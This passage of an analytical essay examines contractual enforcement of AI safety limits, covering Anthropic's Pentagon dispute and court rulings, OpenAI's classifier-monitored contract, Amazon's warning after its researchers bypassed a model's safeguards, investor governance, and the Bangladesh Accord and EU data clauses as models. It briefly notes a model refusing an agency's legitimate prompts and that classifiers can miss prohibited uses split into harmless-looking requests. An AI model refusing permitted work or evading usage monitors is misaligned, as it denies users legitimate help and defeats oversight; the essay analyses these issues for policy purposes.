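Judge Lin drew the same distinction in legal terms. A government that ends a contract or declines to award one is using its "contractual power", as any customer might. Barring a company from all federal work and ordering other companies to shun it is an exercise of "sovereign power". The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. (Export controls, such as those of June 2026, are another threat that an ordinary customer can't make.)

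Anthropic refused anyway. In the inequality for a promisee's choice, the threatened penalty works like a very large W, because giving in would have saved the company billions of dollars. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have valued its reputation for safety among customers and staff, which is part of R. Whatever its mix of motives, Anthropic is a clear example of a promisee that wouldn't give up a safety term for money.

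It is hard to tell how long Anthropic would have held out under the full penalty, because Judge Lin blocked the measures before her with a preliminary injunction on March 26, less than a month after Trump's order. The government later cited reports of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the company hadn't suffered, but Lin gave them little weight because they described a period when her injunction was in force. A startup with a few months of cash might have had to give in before a judge could block the measures.

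### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI listed three uses it wouldn't support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to the conditions in the table.

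| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic can't reach | In the cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
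| What the developer can check | It can't see prompts or risk scores | It can run software that detects prohibited uses, and its security-cleared staff take part |

OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's were. It can update its detection software, called classifiers, and it doesn't have to supply a model without safeguards. It also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't allow. OpenAI can end the agreement if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

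This is a serious answer to the monitoring problem, because a weaker promise that the developer can check may protect people better than a strict one that it can't. In the earlier example, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 50% increases the agency's expected loss from $1.5 million to $15 million, which is more than the $10 million it would gain from the breach.

Technical safeguards can block legitimate work, though. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Classifiers can also miss a prohibited use if each request looks harmless, and a model running in the cloud rather than on a weapon could still help plan an attack or choose targets.

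Critics object that the wording mostly repeats existing law. The weapons prohibition applies only where another rule already requires human control, so it would cover less if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". In the published passage, however, only the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is dated, and that directive regulates such weapons without banning them. OpenAI's reading may depend on unpublished parts of the contract.

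The original surveillance clause was also weak. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seems to allow monitoring under some constraint. Writing to his staff, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company lost, but his concern that surveillance law was out of date applied to this clause, which relied on that law.

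On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Agencies have long bought such data without a warrant, so the limit on using it probably goes further than existing law. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. But the new language covers only intentional surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that a model might gather more than its user intended.

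OpenAI also still has to decide whether to act on what it finds. Better monitoring helps a promisee detect a breach but doesn't give it a reason to enforce the term. If OpenAI ended the agreement, it would lose an important customer, and it has seen how the government treated Anthropic. Its cleared staff might also discover a breach that they couldn't lawfully describe to the public, so the company would face little outside pressure to act.

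### How a rival makes limits cheaper to refuse

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's agreement three days later showed that at least one leading developer would take the work, though on its own terms.

Suppose a model is worth $100 million a year to an agency without usage limits and $90 million with them. If the best alternative is worth $60 million, the agency loses $30 million by refusing the limits, so it accepts them. If a rival then offers a model worth $88 million without limits, the agency loses only $2 million by refusing. Once the rival's model is worth more than $90 million, the agency is better off switching. The limits still reduce the value of the developer's model by $10 million, but the developer can no longer insist on them and keep the customer.

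If the Pentagon can carry out the same surveillance with a rival's model, Anthropic's refusal also does less to reduce the chance of harm, so Δp in the original inequality is smaller. Refusing can still help if it draws attention to the issue. OpenAI's additional language on surveillance came four days after Anthropic's public refusal, and the controversy may have made that language easier to obtain.

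Hegseth's January order strengthened the Pentagon's position further because every part of the department had to make the same demand, while the developers competed with one another to meet it. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or use weaker models. But an agreement among competitors about what they will sell could raise antitrust problems, and each developer would be tempted to break it for a large contract. OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the terms OpenAI had accepted. That could set a common minimum, but only at the level of those terms.

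### Should a vendor decide?

The government's best argument is about who should make military decisions, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. The president and Congress decide what the armed forces may do, and voters elected them but did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects when a supplier of mission-critical AI takes the business and still "reserves control over lawful military uses", because commanders then can't be sure how they will be able to use the system.

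This argument deserves serious attention even from people who support Anthropic's two limits. Another company's chief executive might forbid the military to use a model to defend a particular ally, or change the rules after an election. If the military had several suppliers, officers would also have to remember which limits applied to each model.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Anthropic was declining to sell Claude for two uses, and the Pentagon remained free to buy AI for them elsewhere. The weapons limit also resembles a manufacturer's warning about what a machine can safely do, and Anthropic probably knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails.

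The surveillance limit is harder to defend on those grounds. It rests partly on the view that the law hasn't kept up with technology, and updating the law is Congress's job. But voters can't easily push Congress to restrict surveillance that the government keeps secret. A supplier that knows what its model makes possible may be one of the few parties able to warn the public.

The argument from democracy supports the Pentagon's right to choose suppliers that accept its terms, but it gives much less support to punishing a company that declines them, because a company that loses a sale cannot veto anyone's decisions. Congress could also ban the two uses or expressly allow them, which would settle the question for every supplier.

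### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear cases under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In its *Order* (2026), the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

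| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Anyone who may "manipulate" a system so as to deny its function |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

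The two courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had over Claude. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic couldn't alter a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The D.C. Circuit's majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried at oral argument that the model was "still unpredictable". That concern is reasonable but applies to every large AI model, and the government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" models.

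The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, objects that this treats an openly stated contract term like sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to a narrower set of threats. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that the law covered deceptive acts meant to subvert a system, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

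Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. On the majority's reading, the control that lets a supplier enforce a usage limit could be a reason to exclude that supplier. OpenAI could be especially exposed because it runs its own safeguards and can update them, which gives it more power than Anthropic had to make a model refuse a military request. The Pentagon agreed to those safeguards, which may protect OpenAI, but it had also worked for two years under terms that contained Anthropic's limits.

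Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Pentagon had refused in June to reconsider the designation. The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

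Even a complete court victory for Anthropic wouldn't restore the two limits. Judge Lin, who ruled against the government on almost everything, accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, so it can keep choosing ones that agree to "all lawful uses".

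## Amazon's warning to the government about an Anthropic model

In June 2026, two days after Anthropic released its most powerful public model, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary that Amazon's researchers had got around the model's safeguards, and by the next night nobody could use the model. Amazon gave this warning although it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Shareholders usually gain when a developer releases a model, so they have little reason to draw attention to its safety problems.

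### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. Amazon's researchers found they could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and obtain information that might help an attacker.

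Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy then mentioned it on a White House call about another subject, and officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

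| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy speaks to Bessent |
| June 12, about 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order reaches Anthropic |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has shut off both models worldwide |
| June 26 | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
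| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

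The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic said the government gave the company the 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat. These accounts are partly compatible, since Axios also reports that officials spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model.

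### How serious was the weakness?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness minor and said that other public models could produce the same results without any bypass. It argued that recalling models over problems this narrow would stop every leading developer from releasing anything. Anthropic's later tests supported its claim about other models, finding that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

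Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report".

If other models give an attacker the same help, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduces the chance of an attack, so Δp in the promisee's inequality is close to zero. In response, an administration official said that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. Mythos's lead would matter if the bypass could be extended to Fable 5's more dangerous abilities, because Fable 5 and Mythos share an underlying model. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of testing before the release had found no method that unlocked those abilities broadly.

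The news site Semafor also reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the bypass. Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Anthropic seems to have been right about the particular weakness, though much of the available evidence comes from its own tests.

### What Anthropic promised to get Fable 5 back

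Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists four commitments to the US government:

- Before releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will let officials test the model and its safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help them.
- It will quickly investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
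- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter rejects harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. Such a scale could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for deciding whether a weakness justified a shutdown.

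Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a similar account in a letter seen by Reuters, writing that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, DW reported.

These are safety terms in substance, and the government is the promisee, whether or not a court would treat them as a contract. Anthropic's published version sets no deadlines or penalties, and it leaves room to argue about which advances and bypasses are significant. But the government could impose export controls again, a remedy few promisees have. Anthropic can't end that power by paying, whereas IFC lost its power over the Mundra plant when the borrower repaid its loan.

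That threat may be weaker than it looks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the June order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the export rules weren't designed for models that people use over the internet. The government can also decide not to enforce the commitments, and members of the public would have little chance of doing so themselves.

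### What Amazon could do as an investor

Amazon's shares gave it almost no formal say in Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
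| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% after the company's stock market listing closed on November 20. Amazon could raise its stake to 23.8% by converting the rest of its loan notes into shares, according to *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026). Class N shares carry no votes until their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

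The founders' special share didn't exist in June, because Anthropic issued it just before the listing. But the trust had been able to elect four directors since February. Amazon also put $10 billion into non-voting preferred shares between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

This structure makes it harder for investors to push Anthropic into taking risks for profit, but also to demand more caution. Votes wouldn't have helped Amazon much anyway, because shareholders elect directors and don't usually decide whether a product stays on sale.

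The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic intends them to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. Both would help them judge a safety complaint, but the trust's main power is to choose directors, which is a slow way to deal with a problem in a model that is already public. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and points out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Neither Fortune's nor Axios's account of that week mentions the trust.

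Amazon also has contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement and several financing agreements with its prospectus, but large parts of the commercial agreements are blacked out (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The hidden details include the amounts of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's funding. Zinner describes suppliers' rights over when Anthropic can draw money, what the suppliers must deliver first, and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay rent. These are commercial protections, and there is no evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

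The public record leaves several important questions open:

- Did Amazon have any contractual right to delay a release or demand a repair?
- Could it have stopped offering Fable 5 through its own cloud service?
- Did it ask Anthropic to pause the model before Jassy spoke to officials, and if so, what did Anthropic say?
- Did the government ask Amazon to test the model? Politico's source said it had asked for feedback, but Nolan found the point unclear.

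Amazon may therefore have had no contract right to use. Even if it had one, calling the government was much easier than enforcing a contract, because Jassy could make the call without showing that Anthropic had broken a promise. Amazon would have had to prove that in a lawsuit, which would probably have taken months, and Anthropic could have argued that a minor weakness wasn't a breach.

The call also took the decision away from Amazon. A lender that discovers a breach can sell a waiver, but once Bessent knew about the bypass, Anthropic couldn't have resolved the matter by offering Amazon better terms. That is an advantage for the public, but it also meant that Amazon couldn't limit the government's response, which may have been much harsher than Amazon wanted. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, though he almost certainly knew that the administration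 was already on bad terms with Anthropic after their dispute over military usage limits.

### Why Amazon might have spoken up

Amazon had a lot to lose from hurting Anthropic. Its profits for that quarter included $53.4 billion of non-operating income, which Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) attribute mainly to its Anthropic investment. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). If Amazon's stake was about the same size in June as after the listing, each 1% fall in Anthropic's $965 billion valuation would have cost Amazon $1.4 billion.

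The simplest explanation for the warning is that Amazon really was worried about security. Amazon told Anthropic first, and Jassy's warning covered all the leading developers. The calls from other companies suggest that Amazon wasn't alone in worrying. But the weakness seems to have been minor, and the account of what Jassy said comes from people familiar with Amazon, who had reason to make him look good.

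Amazon's cloud business gave it a selfish reason to care about the same risk. It hosts many companies and public agencies, and it would lose money and customers if many of them were attacked. Amazon therefore has a larger s than an ordinary lender, where s is the share of outsiders' losses that comes back to the promisee. Amazon also sells access to Claude. Cloud marketplaces, including Amazon's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). If an attack had followed and officials had learned that Amazon knew about the weakness, they might not have accepted that telling Anthropic was enough. Amazon's only public explanation was that governments often ask a leading cloud provider about security risks.

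The least flattering explanation for Amazon's warning is rivalry, but it is hard to see how Amazon would have gained from damaging Anthropic. Anthropic says in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon makes its own AI models, and earlier in the year it had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. But it had also announced that Anthropic would use up to five gigawatts of its Trainium chips, compared with about two for OpenAI. Amazon also told the government that every developer's models were worrying, which seems unlikely to have helped OpenAI.

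The two motives that best fit the evidence are concern about security and Amazon's exposure as a cloud host, and Amazon probably acted on both. If so, it spoke up even though its stake in Anthropic gave it a reason to keep quiet, and the losses it feared were mostly in its other businesses. An investment fund with the same stake and no cloud customers would have had less reason to warn the government, and it probably wouldn't have had researchers testing the model.

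### Investors who own a share of everything

Large index funds own shares in nearly every listed company, so when one company harms another, they bear part of the loss. Madison Condon argued in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020) that such investors should want to reduce this harm even if the company causing it becomes less valuable. Condon's main example is climate change, where big investors pressed oil companies to cut emissions that threatened the rest of the investors' portfolios.

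Jeffrey Gordon argues more narrowly in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) that index funds should concentrate on *systematic* risks, such as climate change and financial crises, which affect all companies at once. An investor can protect itself against one company's failure by owning many others, but it can't diversify away a systematic risk. A bank's shareholders may want it to take big gambles, for example, but an investor that owns the whole market also loses money on its other holdings if the bank brings down the financial system. The risk of a large AI catastrophe would be systematic too.

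Suppose a fund owns 7% of every listed company. A release would add $500 million to a developer's value, after allowing for the risk to the developer, and would cause $1 billion of expected harm to everyone else. The fund would gain $35 million from the developer's increase in value. If all the harm fell on listed companies, the fund would lose $70 million and should oppose the release. If less than half did, the fund should support the release. A fund that owned 14% would reach the same answer.

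Diversified owners have a stronger reason to object when developers are racing each other. If $300 million of that $500 million comes from customers taken from a rival, and the fund also owns 7% of the rival, the fund's net gain is only $14 million. It should then oppose the release if more than a fifth of the harm falls on listed companies.

But harm to a portfolio is a poor measure of harm to the public. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), Roberto Tallarita objects that much of the damage from climate change will fall on people and countries that are barely represented in index funds. The objection applies to AI as well. Deaths harm a portfolio far less than they harm the victims and their families, and a model that put millions of people out of work might even raise the profits of the companies that had employed them.

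Index fund managers also keep very little of what they gain for their investors, as Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argued in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019). In the example, if all the harm falls on listed companies, stopping the release leaves the fund $35 million better off. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $17,500 a year, which wouldn't pay for much expert advice about AI. Competing funds could also benefit from its campaign without helping to pay for it.

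Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock explain in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023) that corporate law generally expects directors to act for the company they run, not for its shareholders' other investments. A founder with most of their wealth in one company could reasonably object if its directors gave up profits to protect an index fund's portfolio. This expectation is less of an obstacle at Anthropic, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the company's conduct affects.

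Coordinated pressure from shareholders can also look like a cartel. In 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that the three asset managers had used their holdings in coal companies to reduce output and raise prices. Shareholders who persuaded several AI developers to slow down together might face similar accusations. These would have some basis, because an investor with shares in all the competitors can profit from weaker competition whether or not safety improves.

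Even an index fund that overcame all this couldn't outvote Anthropic's founders. Its Class A shares would carry part of the 49.9% of the general vote that the founders don't control, and the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The fund could still speak to the directors or, like Jassy, to the government. But it couldn't credibly threaten to sell, because an index fund has to hold the companies in its index.

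## Contracts that let the people at risk enforce them

Amazon could warn the government about Fable 5, but the people a misused model might hurt had no contractual right of their own. A contract can give them one, directly or through someone who represents them. Clothing brands and unions signed such a contract for factories in Bangladesh in 2013, and the European Union has written another for companies that send personal data abroad.

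### The Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building full of garment workers in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, 40 clothing brands and retailers signed the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

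Wal-Mart had made its supplier code part of its contracts with factories, but under the Accord, the brands made their promises to unions. The unions therefore didn't have to prove that workers were intended beneficiaries, and the brands couldn't cancel the promises without the unions' consent. By contrast, section 311 often lets the parties to a contract cancel a promise that benefits a third party without that party's consent.

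A steering committee ran the programme. The unions and the brands had three seats each, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair, so the brands couldn't outvote the unions on their own. The committee appointed a safety inspector who was independent of brands, factories and unions. The committee couldn't interfere with the inspector's decisions about when to visit a factory or what to publish unless there was clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence.

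The inspector had to send a report on each factory to the managers, the workers' representatives and the brands within two weeks, and publish it with any repair plan within six. If a factory needed repairs, the brands that bought from it had to make it finish them by a fixed deadline. A factory that refused would get a warning and could eventually lose its orders.

If the unions thought a brand had broken the agreement, they could complain to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

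The Accord also dealt with two problems from the Wal-Mart case, low prices and lost jobs. Brands had to agree to prices that let their main suppliers afford the repairs, or help in another way, such as with a loan. Factories that closed for repairs had to keep paying their workers for up to six months. If workers lost their jobs because a factory lost its orders, the brands had to make reasonable efforts to find them work at safer factories. The brands paid for the inspections in proportion to how much they bought in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each.

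### What happened when the unions sued

IndustriALL and UNI brought an arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and against another that October. In the case that led to the larger known payment, IndustriALL says they argued that the brand hadn't made its factories fix hazards in time.

The arbitration clause named no governing law, no legal seat and no ordinary set of arbitration rules, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (2013) pointed out. If a brand had refused to take part, the unions would have had no obvious court to turn to. Both brands agreed to use a standard set of rules and to make The Hague the seat, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018). But they objected that the claims weren't admissible, and the tribunal didn't reject that objection until September 2017, 14 months after the first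 claim.

Both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. The first settled in December 2017, promising that its suppliers' factories would be repaired, with substantial funds for the work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Settlement agreement reached with one fashion brand in arbitration case* (2017). The second settled in January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their written reply, according to the unions' lawyers at Covington (2018). It agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund that supports the unions' work on pay and conditions. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the unions expected the two settlements to pay for repairs at over 200 factories. By July 2018 both brands had met the terms of their settlements, according to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh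 Accord arbitration cases* (2018).

The unions got much further than Wal-Mart's workers, whose case ended before anyone examined the evidence. But $2 million across 150 factories is about $13,000 per factory, and the settlements came only months before the five-year agreement expired. The tribunal never decided whether either brand had broken the Accord. It also kept the brands' names confidential, so shoppers couldn't avoid them and other brands had less to fear from a claim.

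Bringing the cases cost more than a garment worker could have afforded. The unions had to pay €150,000 towards the tribunal's costs at the start of the two cases, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018). They also needed lawyers in two countries.

A union can also represent workers imperfectly. About 13% of the second brand's payment went not to repairs but to the unions' own fund, which was meant to help workers in supply chains around the world. Nothing suggests that this affected the settlement, but an enforcer that can receive money from a settlement has some reason to accept a smaller repair budget in exchange for a larger contribution to its own fund.

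### Did the factories get safer?

The undated Wikipedia article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* reports that 254 factories had finished their initial repairs and 1,120 had completed more than 90% of theirs. The Accord's own history says the programme helped make workplaces safer for more than two million people.

Those numbers may overstate the contract's effect. After Rana Plaza, some brands would have paid for repairs without the contract to avoid another disaster, and Bangladesh's government had its own fire safety plan. A factory that has completed 90% of its repairs may also have left the most expensive one until last.

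The requirement to pay affordable prices seems to have been the hardest to enforce. It didn't specify a price, and a brand could choose another way to help. A union could use an inspection report to prove a fire door was missing, but it had no comparable evidence that a price was too low. Mark Anner, a labour researcher then at Penn State University, found in *Binding Power* (2018) that prices buyers paid Bangladeshi factories had fallen by about 13% since Rana Plaza.

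### The EU's data clauses

Under EU privacy law, a company needs special safeguards to send personal data to a country whose protections the EU hasn't approved. It can provide these safeguards by signing a standard contract with the company that receives the data. The current version is in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021).

Suppose a hospital in Paris sends its patients' records to a data-processing company in another country. The patients don't sign the contract, but Clause 3 makes them third-party beneficiaries of most of its terms, so they can enforce those terms against either party and claim compensation if a breach harms them.

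The hospital and the company can't remove this protection and still use the contract as their safeguard. They may add terms only if those terms don't contradict the standard ones or reduce patients' rights. If they secretly agree that the company can keep the records for longer, the original time limit still takes priority under Clause 5, which patients can also enforce. They could cancel the whole contract, but the hospital would then need another legal basis for sending the records. The clauses are hard to waive because the hospital and the company rely on them to send the records legally.

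Patients can also ask for a free copy of the contract. The businesses may black out secrets, but must summarise anything a patient couldn't otherwise understand. This is a big improvement on a confidential loan agreement, but reading the contract won't tell a patient whether the company is obeying it. Clause 3 doesn't let patients enforce the terms that allow the hospital to audit the company, so they can't insist on an inspection.

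The contract must also be governed by the law of an EU country that recognises third-party rights, and lawyers doubted whether Irish law did, according to A&L Goodbody's *Irish Government Plugs Gap in Protection under SCCs*. Ireland fixed this 20 days after the Commission adopted the clauses, with a short regulation that lets people sue on them as if they were parties to the contract (Irish Statute Book, *S.I. No. 297 of 2021*, 2021). Lawmakers can therefore remove the privity problem quickly if they want to.

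It is unclear how often people have used Clause 3. In the best-known challenge to data transfers, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, instead complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection regulator, which fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion in 2023. A regulator can demand documents that a private person can't see, and complaining to one is much cheaper than suing. People can also sue directly under EU privacy law, so even a successful claimant may not need Clause 3.

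The likely compensation is small too. In January 2025 an EU court awarded a German man €400 because the European Commission had let his internet address reach Meta in the United States without proper safeguards. The award suggests what a typical Clause 3 claim might be worth, although the case wasn't brought under that clause. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover €400, but an association representing 100,000 people with the same claim could seek €40 million. The EU clauses are meant to allow associations to represent people like this.

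### Comparing the designs

| | Wal-Mart's supplier code | Bangladesh Accord | EU data clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it for the people at risk? | Nobody but Wal-Mart | Unions that signed it | The people themselves, with help from associations |
| How would they learn of a breach? | From workers or Wal-Mart's own audits | From public inspection reports | Often from a regulator or a notice of a data leak |
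| Who pays for a claim? | Wal-Mart | The unions | The person or association suing |
| Can the businesses drop the protection? | Yes | Only if the unions agree | Only if they stop the transfer or find another legal basis |

The Accord's main advantages were that the unions enforcing it already had staff, lawyers and a reason to care, and that published evidence saved them from having to discover each hazard themselves. The EU clauses protect better against a waiver, but they rely on individuals who usually can't detect a breach and would gain little by proving one.

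Neither contract set money aside for claims. The brands funded the inspections, but the unions had to raise the money for arbitration. If the unions had been poorer, the brands could have ignored the reports with less risk.

### Applying this to AI

The people at risk from a dangerous AI model have no equivalent of a garment workers' union. They include nearly everyone, and each would rather someone else paid for enforcement.

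Compensation may also be worthless after a catastrophe, because the developer may be bankrupt and the victims may be dead. An AI contract should therefore copy the Accord's emphasis on repairs before a disaster, and let the enforcer stop a release rather than just claim damages afterwards.

It would have to work much faster than the Accord did. The first arbitration took 17 months to reach a settlement, by which time an AI developer might have released several new models. The contract could stop the release automatically if an independent evaluator reports a failed test, and give an arbitrator 21 days to decide whether the evaluator was right. In the earlier example, a head start of a few months was worth $500 million to the developer. If that means three months, a mistaken 21-day delay might cost nearly $120 million, much less than the $1 billion in expected harm from the release.

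Publishing evidence is riskier for AI than for factories, because a full report on a model's weaknesses might help an attacker, while a report on a missing fire door doesn't help anyone start a fire. The evaluator could publish whether the model passed and give the details only to the enforcer.

### A trustee

Borrowers who sell bonds to thousands of investors often sign a contract with a trustee who acts for all the investors. An AI developer could similarly make a trustee for the public a party to its safety contract. The trustee would receive the test results and have the right to ask for an order delaying a release. As a party, the trustee could enforce the contract without having to persuade a court that the public was an intended beneficiary.

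A bond trustee usually does little before a default, and after one it can refuse to sue until the bondholders promise to cover its costs. The public couldn't make that promise, so the developer would have to pay into an enforcement fund in advance. In the lender example, enforcement cost $20 million. A fund of that size would equal about 0.002% of Anthropic's value in June 2026.

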